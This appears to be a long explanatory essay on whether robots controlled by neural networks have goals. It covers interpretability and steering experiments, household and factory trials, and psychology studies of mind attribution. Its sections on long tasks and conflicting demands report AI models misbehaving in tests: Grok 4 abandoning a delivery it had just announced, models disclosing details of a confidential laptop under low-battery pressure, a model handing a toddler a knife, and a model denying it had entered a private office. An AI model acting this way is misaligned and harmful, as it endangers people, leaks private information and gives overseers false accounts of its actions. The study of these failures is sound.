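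The finer differences in π0.5 are uncertain. Copying activity for every layer is slow, so Wulff and Cangelosi mostly used attribution patching, which estimates the effect of a copy from the slope of the error without making the copy. When they made real copies for some layers, the two methods agreed closely for GR00T N1.7 (correlation 0.95) but hardly at all for π0.5 (correlation 0.09). For reversed directions in π0.5, the estimates had the wrong sign.

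They also compared every predicted movement with the original demonstration. A large error after "left" is changed to "right" could mean that the robot now heads right, or only that the new word has disrupted its movement. Wulff and Cangelosi say the experiment shows that language influences the movement, but not that the robot interprets the language correctly. The experiment still adds to the empty-prompt tests, because a word can affect a movement without changing whether the task succeeds.

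### Steering how the robot moves and what it picks up

Many neurons in these networks each add a fixed pattern to the network's activity, with a strength that depends on the input. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, treated each pattern as the network's final output and checked which words it made most likely. They grouped neurons whose top words related to being slow, fast, low or high, and held each group at a fixed level of activity.

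In simulation, OpenVLA moved its gripper about 28% further on average with the "fast" group of neurons active than with the "slow" group active. The researchers then tried the method on a real arm with π0-FAST, after training it on demonstrations that varied in speed and height but weren't labeled for either. The "low" group produced the lowest paths and the "slow" group the slowest commands. But the "high" and "fast" groups made almost no difference, perhaps because the robot's normal movements were already high and fast. Activating a random group had little effect, and adding the corresponding word to the prompt did less than activating the neurons. In the speed tests, the researchers calculated the commands for each intervention, but the arm carried out only the unmodified ones.

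Neurons tied to the word "slow" can slow a robot's commands, even though nothing in the robot data connected the word to slower commands. This suggests that the network has kept some of what it learned from text in a form that still affects movement. But slowness is a way of doing things rather than an outcome, so the result is little evidence about whether the robot has goals.

Buurmeijer and colleagues steered choices between objects as well as ways of moving. They fitted probes to 50 of π0.5's own attempts, then pushed the model's internal activity towards the option they wanted it to choose.

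| Preferred choice on a real robot | Unmodified π0.5 | Changed prompt | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a mug of coffee by its handle, not its rim | 14% | 46% | 74% |
| Take a banana, not a metal fork, for a blender | 52% | 40% | 100% |
| Take a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven | 48% | 62% | 100% |

The unmodified robot chose the banana over the fork about half the time, which suggests that it had no settled preference for keeping metal out of a blender. The engineers supplied that preference by setting the target. Activity in the robot's own network could determine the choice, and the prompt affected this activity much less than a direct push did. The success rates don't show exactly what the push represented in the network. It could have been the banana, or a reach to the side where the banana usually lay. Swapping the two objects, as in the apple and banana experiment, would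 help distinguish these possibilities.

### Could the interventions mislead?

All this evidence comes from networks whose states an experimenter has altered. A network may never enter such a state on its own, so its reaction could be a poor guide to how it normally works.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025, led by a different Grant from the one in the robot study) shows how easily this happens. Suppose the natural states of two neurons fill a circle of radius 1, and two of those states are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Combining the first number of the first state with the second number of the second gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle.

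Some unnatural states are harmless because later layers ignore the difference, but others produce the expected behaviour by a route that the network never normally uses. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) demonstrates this with a tiny network that sorts inputs into two classes, A and B. It has three internal units, the third of which stays silent for every natural input. When the average difference between the classes was added to a B input, the network output "A" as expected, but for one of the inputs it did so only because the silent unit had switched on. The paper points out that this is hard to detect in a real network because nobody knows beforehand which interventions succeed for the right reason.

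The activity that the robot study injected was unusual. On one measure of distance from normal activity, it averaged 46.9 at layer 16 of π0.5, compared with 18.0 for untouched runs. The robot team replies that random pushes of the same size took the network at least as far from normal, yet produced task A's movements no more often than chance. This shows that not just any large disturbance would have sent the arm along task A's path, but it doesn't rule out hidden routes, because those also depend on the direction of the push. The worry is less serious for full replays, since the injected activity is a natural state from another run and the output follows from it almost automatically.

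Hidden routes are a greater concern for steering and for the push that stood in for the missing instruction. When the robot team replaced the filler's activity with the average activity from runs with the real instruction, π0.5 succeeded in 137 of 150 episodes, almost as often as with the instruction itself. This edit had the same effect as the artificial push while staying closer to what the network normally does, which makes hidden routes somewhat less of a concern for the push.

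The best protection against artefacts of patching is to combine different kinds of evidence. *Causal Analysis* does this for MolmoBot, whose action expert normally reads from 36 layers. Patching had suggested that layer 24 and its neighbours were important. A version trained to read only three of these layers averaged 46.7% success over 3,000 simulated episodes, compared with 46.9% for the original and 17.8% for a version that read only layer 12. The three-layer version completed whole tasks without any copied activity, so its success can't be an artefact of patching.

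### Choosing a goal or choosing a routine

In several of these models, one part of the network seems to select the task and another to produce the movements. In SmolVLA, injecting activity from another task into the action expert usually sent the arm to the wrong place, while injecting it into the vision-language part mostly made the robot stall. This resembles the division between ends and means when a person decides to clear the table and then works out how to carry the plates.

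However, a jukebox also has one part that selects a record and another that plays it, and nobody thinks a jukebox wants anything. The important question is whether the robot selects an outcome, which it could bring about in various ways, or a routine. In the apple and banana experiment, the same activity for "banana" led to different movements depending on where the banana was, and a jukebox does nothing similar. This is evidence that the robot selects an outcome, or at least an object.

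The habits seen in the behavioural tests are still real. Zhang and colleagues traced some of them to a direct route from the words to the movement, which competes with a route through the picture. *Causal Analysis* gives evidence for the second route, since it found that the image positions in π0.5 also come to carry the location of the requested object. Both routes seem to exist in the same network. Which one controls the movement probably depends on the training and the scene, so a robot could be pursuing the bowl in one kitchen and repeating a practised reach in another.

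Even the route through the picture may not involve a belief about where the bowl is. *Causal Analysis* leaves open whether the deeper layers hold a location or a plan for a particular movement. They could also hold both at once, as in Millikan's pushmi-pullyu representations. Editing the state and then telling the robot to wipe around the bowl could help distinguish these possibilities. The experiments also didn't test whether the push that replaced the instruction would still make π0.5 carry out a task once the result was no longer useful.

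## Observations of robots on long tasks in homes and workplaces

A robot clearing a whole kitchen has to notice when a bowl has slipped, try another method if the first keeps failing, and pause if a child walks in. A person who wants the kitchen clear does all this without instructions, so a robot that did the same would have a better claim to a goal of its own. Short benchmark tasks, such as picking up one banana, give a robot little chance to behave this way.

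### How often robots finish the job

Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, describes a fairly strict test by Figure, a Californian company that makes humanoid robots. Robots running its Helix 2.5 system tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes where they had never trained. A trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole chore, which happened 56% of the time. A version with the same training on the chores, but without Figure's dataset of human behaviour, succeeded 9% of the time. Because Figure chose the chores and trained the robots for them elsewhere, the test measures whether a robot can do an assigned chore in an unfamiliar home. It doesn't show whether a robot would notice unprompted that a bed needed making.

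*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system that splits the work between two models. A reasoning model monitors the room, breaks the user's goal into subgoals, passes them to a vision-language-action (VLA) model and tracks progress until the job is done. The jobs last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions. In one example, a user asks a humanoid called Apollo to put a watering can into a green bin on the bottom shelf. The robot walks to the table, picks up the can, takes a few steps to the shelves and puts the can in the bin.

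Robots still often fail at the individual actions that make up such jobs. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives DeepMind's own figures for Apollo, which picked things up 76.3% of the time from a shelf, 68.4% from a table and 45.7% from the floor. With more dexterous hands, it unscrewed a light bulb 92% of the time but screwed one in only 36%.

At rates like these, a long job depends on whether the robot tries again. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the robot makes up to $k$ attempts at each of $n$ objects, its chance of picking up all of them is

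$$P=\left[1-(1-p)^k\right]^n.$$

Suppose there are five toys on the floor and each attempt to pick one up succeeds with probability $p = 0.457$. With one attempt per toy, the robot clears the floor about 2% of the time. With up to three, it does so about 42% of the time. These figures assume that the attempts are independent. A robot that repeats the same bad reach gains almost nothing from a second attempt, and one that doesn't notice it has missed won't try again. So persistence helps most when the robot also changes its method. DeepMind designed its system to correct itself when a step fails, but the benefit depends heavily on how often it does so.

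Robots make some corrections within a single step. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the man who devised a set of everyday challenges describes a robot spreading peanut butter. It judges how hard it is pressing by watching the knife bend down and crush the bread. He says this works far better than he expected. Robots beat his challenges within months, and he now thinks home robots are at least six years away, compared with his earlier estimate of at least 15.

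Factory robots work much longer hours, but their tasks are short. According to Salvador, an earlier Figure robot moved more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours during a ten-month pilot at a BMW plant, or about one part every 50 seconds. Each part is a new job, and a robot could do 90,000 of them without remembering any. The same applies to a pick-and-pack pilot at Mercedes-Benz, for which EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) gives a 96% success rate. That pilot involved Gemini Robotics 2.5, which Parada describes as DeepMind's most capable VLA in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026).

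Ranking the systems by these numbers would be a mistake. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* points out that robotics has many benchmarks but few up-to-date leaderboards, partly because running a benchmark is expensive. Companies also choose which demonstrations to show. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* calls one task the longest and most complex that a humanoid had completed autonomously. A recording of one completed run shows that the robot can do the task, but not how many attempts it took.

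A robot's completion rate doesn't show how much of the work a person did. Two robots could each finish eight jobs out of ten, one alone and the other with an operator taking over whenever a grasp looked difficult. The second robot's apparent persistence would partly be the operator's. Buyers of NEO, a home robot from the company 1X, can schedule remote supervision by an expert for difficult tasks. 1X is open about this, but someone watching a video can't tell whether a person is at the controls. Salvador argues that such help must count when we assess a robot's autonomy. Her report gives no count of interventions for the 56% figure, so we can't tell how much of that work, if any, people did.

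### Passing the butter

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems in real settings, has published unusually detailed records of how a robot behaves on long tasks. In *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025), language models drove a small wheeled robot around an office. The robot had a camera, a laser scanner and a tray, but no arms. On each turn the model received information about its surroundings, reasoned in text and picked one action, such as driving forward, taking a photo, looking at the map, sending a message or waiting. This setup removed most of the difficulty of movement but still required the model to plan.

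Six models each attempted six tasks five times. Three people who had not seen the office layout or the tasks beforehand did the same tasks by steering the robot through a web page that offered the same actions. The people averaged 95%, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 40%.

| Task | Average of the six models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Find packages near the exit | 63% | 100% |
| Say which package holds the butter | 43% | 100% |
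| Notice that the recipient has moved | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the recipient takes the butter | 10% | 67% |
| Reach the kitchen in short stages | 20% | 100% |
| Do the whole delivery | 27% | 100% |

Each model made only five attempts at each task, so one lucky run adds 20 percentage points to its score. The zero in the third row is less likely to be due to chance because it comes from 30 attempts. In that task, the person who asked for the butter had left the place marked on the map. To pass, the robot only had to notice this and then ask or look elsewhere. The test resembles moving the bowl, but on a larger scale. A robot whose goal was to get the butter to a person should respond to that person's absence, but the models apparently treated reaching the marked place as completing the task.

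The waiting task shows something similar. Grok 4 announced that the butter had arrived and six seconds later sent the robot back to its dock, with the butter still on it if nobody had taken it. The model carried out the steps of a delivery, but sending the robot back so soon defeated their purpose. Only three of the 30 runs counted as successes, even though the model just had to say it would wait for confirmation. People didn't always wait either, which Sharrock and colleagues attribute partly to the messaging setup.

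In the kitchen task, each move could cover at most four metres, so the models had to divide the route into stages. They kept choosing points on a straight line to the kitchen, ignoring the walls. Claude Opus 4.1 got there in 60% of its runs, but Sharrock and colleagues think this was luck, because after repeated failures the robot had drifted round a corner until the kitchen was within range. The robot persisted, in a sense, but hardly replanned. In another task, Opus 4.1 turned the wrong way while trying to get a better view of the packages, concluded that it was lost, and changed its plan by abandoning the task and heading back to base.

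### Newer models at the controls

The models in Butter-Bench date from 2025, and general-purpose models have since become much better at running robots. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, can control an arm directly from camera images. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee gave Astra a cheap arm, some brushes and a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge to copy. Its fifth version was very good. If Astra compared each earlier painting with the picture and changed its strokes, it was correcting its own work towards a goal, but if the employee told it what was wrong each time, he supplied part of the correction.

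In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, Toropov (2026) tested Astra on a two-armed robot. On the harder of two tests of picking out the right object, Astra succeeded 90% of the time when it controlled the movements from images, compared with 30% for a conventional control program. When it could only choose from ready-made motions described in words, much as SayCan does, it succeeded 25% of the time on the easier test. Le Fil Robotique's *Exploration systématique des capacités de GPT-6 Astra comme politiques incarnées* (2026) reports 48% success for Astra combined with π0.5 on part of a benchmark called RoboDojo. These results show a large gain in skill, but they don't measure whether Astra would notice that the person waiting for an object had left the room.

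In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 program a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first prompt, and approved the model's commands and each move to the next task. Opus 4.7 took under 10 minutes for four tasks, such as connecting to the robot's sensors. The year before, two teams of employees who weren't roboticists had taken 181 and 361 minutes for the same tasks, the faster one with help from an older Claude model.

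Opus 4.7 couldn't get the ball back. Its program put the robot behind the ball and knocked the ball towards the start, which was the right plan, but it had no way to keep correcting the robot's movements as the ball rolled. People steering by hand had succeeded because they saw the ball drift off course and adjusted the next nudge. The human teams also failed when they had to write a program to do it, while a researcher with more robotics experience succeeded, so the task was hard but feasible.

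A model can also correct itself between attempts. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) introduces a test in which language models control a simulated humanoid on ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practises a task five times and keeps only the notes and code it has written. It then attempts the task in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. This closely resembles the robot that writes "wet bowls slip, use both arms" in a file, which might count as an agent on Butlin's later view. An experimenter could test whether a model relies on its notes by removing them, or replacing them with notes from another task, and seeing whether its scores fall.

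### When the battery runs low

During the development of Butter-Bench, a robot's battery was running down and its charging dock stopped working. The software kept giving Claude Sonnet 3.5 the task of redocking. After two failures, the model sensibly suggested that a person check the dock. Nobody fixed it, and about twenty attempts later the model was producing pages of melodrama, including a therapy report on its "docking anxiety" and a musical about failing to dock.

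The robot kept trying to recharge because its software repeated the instruction after every failure, so its persistence doesn't show distress or a strong desire to recharge. Its text reads like a parody and includes a line from the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. A model trained on human writing can produce parody without wanting to recharge. Grey Walter's tortoises produced no language, but they are better evidence of something like a need because a low battery changed where they went. A similar test for the office robot is whether it breaks off a delivery to charge and returns to the delivery afterwards. Sharrock and colleagues couldn't reproduce the episode with newer models. Claude Sonnet 4 only used more capital letters and emojis each time it failed.

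Sharrock and colleagues then tried to use the robot's low battery to bargain with the models. They led the models to believe that the charger was broken, and asked for confidential information from an unattended laptop in exchange for fixing it. Claude Opus 4.1 sent a picture of the screen, perhaps without understanding that it was confidential. GPT-5 wouldn't share what was on the screen but told the person where to find the laptop. In the exchanges the paper prints, however, a colleague simply asks the robot to go to a desk and describe what it sees. The models may have been complying with that request rather than trying to get the charger fixed. Making the same requests of a fully charged robot would help show whether the low battery influenced the responses.

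### Interruptions and conflicting demands

Some robots manage two aims at once in a simple way. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes a humanoid that stops when a person comes near and resumes work on its own once the area is clear. The robot still has its task while it is stopped, which a reflex to stop would not achieve alone. Developers decided in advance which aim takes priority, as they did for the robot vacuum that returns to its charger. The system also has to judge when to ask a person for help. This makes counts of interventions harder to interpret, because a robot that asks at the right moment may be showing better judgement than one that never asks.

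Changing a robot's instructions partway through a task could test whether it weighs one goal against another. Suppose a kitchen robot is carrying a bowl to the sink when someone says "bring me a cup instead". With π0.5, the software could replace the old prompt with the new one on the next cycle, and nothing would remain of the old goal except the bowl in the gripper. Switching to the cup would therefore be weak evidence that the robot had weighed the two goals. It would be stronger evidence if the robot put the bowl down somewhere safe, fetched the cup and then came back for the bowl.

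Conflicts between aims are harder to resolve when nobody has ranked the aims for the situation. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models on six everyday scenarios, first as written descriptions and then with the models controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written versions. In the simulation, Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The scenarios are designed to provoke failures, so these rates don't predict what would happen in a real home. Bhamidipaty and colleagues say that the models often fail to understand their surroundings when they control the robot. If Haiku 5.5 didn't recognize that it was handing the knife to a toddler, the fault lay in how it represented the room, and its priorities may have been the same as in the written version.

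In the same study, Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100 runs, even though it knew or suspected that it had gone in. A robot's account of its own conduct can therefore be false even when the model has the relevant information. The reasons it gives for its actions may also be unreliable. When a model writes that it is turning to get a better view of a bag, the sentence may have led to the turn, or it may be a plausible comment on a turn that would have happened anyway. Editing the sentence before the robot acts, as with the kitchen robot's file of goals, would help show whether the sentence affects the turn.

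### Starting something unasked

| System | Who set the goal | Who chose the steps | What it might start by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics 2 | The user | The reasoning model | Stopping for people, as its developers intended |
| Butter-Bench robot | A person sending messages | The language model | Moving to a useful spot when idle, as its prompt told it to |
| Opus 4.7 and the robot dog | The researchers | The model, with its commands approved by a person | Nothing, since a person approved each new task |

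The middle row is the easiest to misread. Andon Labs' prompt told the office robot that when it had nothing left to do, it should put itself in the best position to help in future. The model had to work out where that was, so it chose a subgoal to carry out a standing order. A visitor who saw the robot finish its work and go to wait near the kitchen would probably call that initiative. One possible exception is a model that tried to warn people about some stairs. It drove closer to photograph them, misjudged the movement and went over the edge.

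Outside robotics, AI agents do more of their own accord. *Researchers Stranded an AI Agent on a Virtual Island* (Wright, 2026) describes Eko, an agent that MIT researchers left to act on its own in a virtual world for up to 30 hours at a time. Agents like Eko invented games, built temples and drew mandalas, and Eko spelled out its name in blocks. Nobody seems to have asked them to build temples. But a system that is repeatedly prompted for its next action will keep producing actions, so activity alone is weak evidence of initiative. If Eko had gone back to repair a temple after somebody knocked it down, that would be stronger evidence.

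Someone could run a similar test on the kitchen robot by leaving it switched on with a dirty bowl on the counter and no instruction. π0.5 would wait for a prompt. A robot controlled by a language model might well take the bowl to the sink, and an observer would first need to check whether its prompt told it to keep busy.

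## Studies of how people attribute minds to robots

If a robot left alone with a dirty bowl took it to the sink, many people watching would say it wanted to clean up, usually without checking its prompt. Psychologists have studied when people talk about robots this way, what leads them to do it, and how literally they mean it.

### Mechanical and mental explanations

The best-known questionnaire on the subject is the InStance test, named after Dennett's intentional stance. In *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?* (2019), Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues showed 106 Italian speakers 34 short photo stories about the humanoid robot iCub. In one story, iCub is playing cards and leans over while its opponent is looking away. Participants moved a slider between the explanations that iCub lost its balance and that it was trying to cheat.

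On a scale from 0 (fully mechanical) to 100 (fully mental), the average rating was 40.7, so people leaned slightly towards mechanical explanations. But the averages for individual stories ranged from 10 to 78. Of the 89 participants who knew nothing about robots, 27 had an average rating above 50.

Marchesi and colleagues conclude from the overall average, which was well above 0, that people sometimes adopt the intentional stance. That is an easy standard to meet, because anyone who stops the slider a little short of the mechanical end raises the average. The large differences between stories are better evidence, since they suggest that people were responding to what iCub seemed to be doing. Ratings of a human in the same stories would be a useful comparison, but when Marchesi and colleagues tried this, participants found it very strange to explain a person's behaviour mechanically.

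A slider also can't show whether people would have thought of the mental explanation themselves, so Kopecka and Such (2025), in *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, let people write their own. They showed each of 180 people in the UK a picture of one of three household robots: Toyota's HSR, which has a single arm with a gripper; the humanoid Nao; or Nadine, which looks very much like a woman. Each participant read descriptions of ten of the robot's actions, mostly chores, and wrote the explanation they would expect the robot to give.

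Across the 1,800 explanations, people cited a mental capacity in 64% of those for HSR, 72% of those for Nao and 74% of those for Nadine. Nearly all of these were about what the robot wanted, perceived or thought. Only four were about a feeling, and two were about a choice between alternatives.

The high figure for HSR depends partly on how Kopecka and Such classified the answers. They counted "To keep the plant healthy" as a desire and "The fridge was empty" as a perception, though neither contains a word for a mental state. Someone could say a garden sprinkler is there to keep the plants healthy without thinking it wants anything. The comparison between robots is less affected, because they applied the same rules to all three, but the correlation with human likeness was weak (0.18). HSR did receive more explanations in machine language, such as references to its sensors.

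### Faces, movement and conversation

The philosophers Fiala, Arico and Nichols have proposed a model of why people attribute minds to robots. Sytsma describes and tests it in *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind*. In their model, a fast, automatic process classifies something as an agent if it has a face, interacts with others or moves in a distinctive way. People are then inclined to attribute all sorts of mental states to it, including pain, although slower reflection can override this inclination.

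Sytsma and Edouard Machery had earlier asked people about Jimmy, a simple robot with a camera, wheels and two grasping arms. Jimmy's job, much like the kitchen robot's, was to find a box of a certain colour and put it in front of a door. People with little or no training in philosophy tended to agree that Jimmy saw red but deny that it felt pain. Fiala and colleagues suspected that people said "saw" only because the question gave them no other way to say that Jimmy had processed the colour. When they added options such as "detected green", only 7 of 25 people chose "saw green". But only 16 of 28 chose it for Timmy, an ordinary student doing the same task, so the list seems to have discouraged people from choosing an answer that was obviously true.

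Sytsma repeated the experiment with 90 people and the colour blue. This time 42% said that Jimmy saw blue, and 67.5% said that Timmy did. He then asked another 100 people whether Jimmy "saw the blue box", and slightly more than half agreed. Whether most people say that this robot sees therefore seems to depend on small details of the question.

Other experiments vary what the robot does. In *Attribution of Selfhood Based on Simple Behavioral Cues*, 80 people watched five-second videos in which a robot ran into a cardboard cube and either pushed it along or stopped on contact. They rated the pushing robot higher for causing things to happen (67 against 37), but the stopping robot higher for sensitivity to its context (59 against 40). They apparently took stopping as a sign that the robot had noticed the cube, though the robot would have looked the same if its motor had cut out.

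Conversation can have a similar effect. *The Impact of Adaptive Emotional Alignment on Mental State Attribution* (2025) compared two versions of the robot Nao, one of which adapted what it said to people's emotions. People who talked to the adaptive version credited Nao with more knowledge (25.5 points against 21.5) and more emotion (20 against 15.1). But this version also said things like "I've felt frustrated", so participants may partly have been repeating what Nao had told them.

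Eyes may do little to make people attribute a mind to a working robot. In *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction*, one group saw a robot whose eyes signalled where its arm would move next, a second saw arrows instead, and a third saw no signal. The groups did not differ in how much of a mind they attributed to the robot, but with only 14 people in each, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

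### What people expect a robot to do with its desires

Datteri (2026), in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots*, argues that this research has covered only half of the intentional stance. Researchers have tested whether people credit a robot with beliefs and desires, but not whether people expect it to act rationally on them, and a prediction depends on that second assumption. Knowing that a robot wants the bowl doesn't tell us where its arm will go unless we also assume something about how its wants lead to movements.

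Datteri's example is a robot vacuum whose battery light has just come on. Two people agree that it wants to recharge and believes its dock is in the kitchen. One assumes that it will do whatever is most rational, while the other assumes only that it follows a rule, such as "if it wants to recharge and believes the dock is in a certain room, it turns towards that room". Both expect it to head for the kitchen. But the second person might also think that the robot turns in a full circle and stops in some conditions, and then their expectations would differ. A third person could credit the vacuum with the same belief and desire but expect it to act irrationally, perhaps because she thinks that only humans are rational.

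People can also assume that a system is rational without assuming that it has a mind. The psychologist John Anderson developed a method for working out a system's best behaviour from its goal, its surroundings and the limits on its computing. A person could use this method to predict what a robot will do without attributing any beliefs to the robot.

Datteri argues that the InStance test can't distinguish between these views. Someone who says that iCub was trying to cheat may still think of the cheating as a mechanism that runs in a fixed way. One of the supposedly mechanical options is that iCub "tracked the girl's hand movements", which arguably implies that something in iCub represents where her hand is. Datteri thinks many people may credit robots with beliefs and goals that interact mechanically, but nobody has yet tested this.

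He draws a possible test from an experiment on infants by György Gergely and colleagues. One group of 12-month-olds repeatedly saw a ball curve around an obstacle to reach its destination. When the obstacle was gone, they were more surprised if the ball took the same curve than if it went straight, although they had never seen it go straight. They seem to have expected the ball to take the shortest available path. Researchers could show adults a robot arm reaching around a cereal box to get a bowl, then remove the box and ask them to draw the arm's next reach. A straight line would suggest that they expect the arm to act rationally, in the narrow sense of taking the shortest available path, while a curve would suggest that they expect it to repeat its earlier movement.

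### Robots as puppets

*Can empathy affect the attribution of mental states to robots?* (2023) notes that most studies in this field measure attribution with verbal questions, usually in a laboratory. People's answers may not match how they treat a robot. *Neural dynamics of mental state attribution to social robot faces* describes a conflict between people's intuitive tendency to treat robots as if they had minds and their explicit opinion that robots are machines.

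Clark and Fischer (2023), in *Social robots as depictions of social agents*, argue that people can talk about what a robot wants without contradicting themselves, even if they don't believe the machine wants anything. They compare social robots, which are designed to interact with people, to puppets. A person watching Honda's humanoid Asimo can think about the machinery, about the machinery as a prop that looks and moves like somebody, or about the character the prop depicts. "Asimo's battery is flat" is about the machinery, while "he likes to kick soccer balls" is about the character. In the same way, people can say that Kermit the Frog is annoyed without believing that the puppet is.

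Clark and Fischer cite a study in which 90 children and teenagers spent 15 minutes with a humanoid robot called Robovie. Afterwards, 60% said that Robovie had feelings and 89% said that a person could sell it, so at least 49% must have said both. Clark and Fischer think the participants took the first question to be about the character and the second about the artefact. But people sell puppies, which have feelings, so the two answers are compatible even if the participants took both questions literally.

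The way people switch between perspectives is better support. In one recording, a robot serving drinks says "Cheers!" to a woman, who raises her glass and replies. She then starts talking to her friends in Danish in front of the robot, which would be rude if the robot were a person. Some people don't play along at all. When a robot greeted visitors in the lobby of a Danish concert hall, 78% returned the greeting, but in a laboratory, only 40% of people returned a greeting from a robotic wheelchair.

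The proposal drew many published replies, which Clark and Fischer answer in *On depicting social agents* (2023). Several critics argue that people treat robots as real social agents, especially during interactions. Clark and Fischer reply that seeing something as a real agent implies that it isn't one, which is unconvincing because people see real dogs as real dogs. Clark and Fischer also define a genuine social agent as a living being, which excludes robots. Their more persuasive reply is that strong reactions to robots don't count against their view, because people also cry at films while knowing that the actors are fine.

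Ziemke and Thellman describe a pedestrian who wonders whether a driverless car has seen her. She seems to be thinking about the car itself, not a character it depicts. Clark and Fischer answer that this isn't a social interaction, because she and the car aren't communicating, and that she would deny that the car literally sees her. The same reply would apply to most of what people say about a kitchen robot, because nobody built its arms to portray anyone, so "It wants the bowl" would be a metaphor. That may be right, but around half of Sytsma's participants said that the robot Jimmy saw the box even when they could have said only that it detected the box.

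Others doubt that anyone can test the proposal. *The Dorian Gray Refutation* objects that it is too vague and that no data show how well it predicts. Rueben (2023), in *Meta-cognition about social robots could be difficult*, adds that people may be unable to report accurately how they think about a robot. Clark and Fischer reply that their view fits existing findings and explains some that its rivals don't. They also make at least one easily checked prediction. In an earlier survey, people read a description of a robot called Kismet and rated its capacity for things like hunger and pride. The description used "his" and mentioned natural interaction. Clark and Fischer expect that the ratings would change if the questions were about Kismet's machinery.

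Malle and Zhao accept that today's robots are largely a pretence, but think future ones will really do what current ones only depict. Clark and Fischer answer that robots will always be artefacts intended to depict agents. Their answer doesn't settle the matter, because an artefact can have the ability it was built to imitate, as aeroplanes have the ability to fly.

### What the attributions are evidence of

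In many experiments with social robots, a hidden person controls what the robot says and does. Participants who don't suspect this would presumably describe the robot the same way if a neural network were in control. Kopecka and Such's participants never saw the robot move, and Marchesi and colleagues digitally edited the pictures in ten of their 34 stories. Researchers can therefore learn from participants' answers when people naturally explain behaviour in mental terms, but almost nothing about what produced the behaviour.

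These studies provide very little evidence about agency on accounts that tie it to internal mechanism or to a history of learning, as Butlin's does. They matter more on accounts like Dennett's, which depend on how well describing a system as an agent predicts its behavior. But a description can come naturally to people and still predict a robot's behavior badly, so researchers would have to score people's predictions as well as their choice of words.

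Researchers could do this by moving the bowl and asking people where the robot arm will go. Half of them would first hear that the robot wants the bowl, and the other half that it tends to repeat the reaches it learned in training. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, π0.5 mostly went to the old position, so if the arm ran on that model, people who thought the robot wanted the bowl would probably make worse predictions.

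## Whether an agent's motivation must include human values

List and Pettit's conditions for agency require a motivational state but leave its content open, so they don't require a robot to share human values. People want the kitchen robot to put bowls in the sink because they eat from bowls and dislike a mess. On List and Pettit's account, the robot could be an agent without sharing any of that outlook, even if its only goal were to turn every bowl upside down on the floor.

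Somebody who says that agency requires human values could mean several things:

- An artificial agent's goals must come from people.
- Its goals must resemble ours, or we couldn't recognise it as an agent.
- It must see something good in what it aims at.
- It must care about right and wrong.

One can accept any of these claims without the others. A robot that guards a drug laboratory, for example, has a goal that came from people, but it need not care about right and wrong.

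### Where the goals come from

Popa (2021) argues in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that an AI system's agency always depends on human goals. Her main example is a program that monitors a user's mental health. It learns which inputs are warning signs, and when it is unsure, it overestimates the risk of self-harm. She argues that the program's calculations can't fully explain this caution, and that it makes sense only because the designers wanted people to seek help. The program may set sub-goals, but they serve a goal that people chose. It can therefore have minimal agency, but "the goal does not belong to the AI itself".

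She thinks animals are different because survival and reproduction are biological goals for them. She would not say the same of artificial organisms, even if they could reproduce. Their offspring would exist because researchers had decided, for example, that reproduction took fewer resources than making each generation from scratch.

Popa's main concern is responsibility. Suppose a toy robot learns by itself to run around a flat and injures a child. Nobody programmed that behaviour, so it may be unclear who is responsible. Popa says we should ask what the toy was for and which other norms, such as safety, its makers should have respected. Her concern is a good reason to consider the designers' goals when we assign blame, but a weaker reason to include those goals in the definition of agency. We can hold a dog's owner responsible for a bite without thinking that the dog was pursuing the owner's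 goal.

The designers' goal can also differ from what steers the machine. π0.5's developers wanted it to fetch the object named in the instruction, but when researchers swapped two objects, it usually reached for the named object's old location. An observer who knew only the developers' goal would have predicted the wrong movement. Popa could call this a malfunction, and that is the right description for deciding who should fix it, but we have to study the robot to find out what moved the arm.

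*Machine Intentions* discusses a related objection, that a machine's agency is at most derived from its designer's. The essay compares the kind of programming this objection assumes to a wind-up toy car whose route depends on the notches in a plastic disk. Whoever cuts the notches decides where the car goes. But if the car could cut new notches whenever it met an obstacle, it might take a route that nobody had chosen. The Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity were a little like this, because mission control chose the destination but the rovers mapped the ground and compared possible routes.

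Popa would point out that the destination still came from people, but many human goals come from other people too. A child may care about tidy rooms only because her parents taught her to. The goal is still hers if she keeps tidying when they are away, gives up other things to do it and could come to reject it. Whether the goal is hers seems to depend on the part it plays in her life now, not on who gave it to her.

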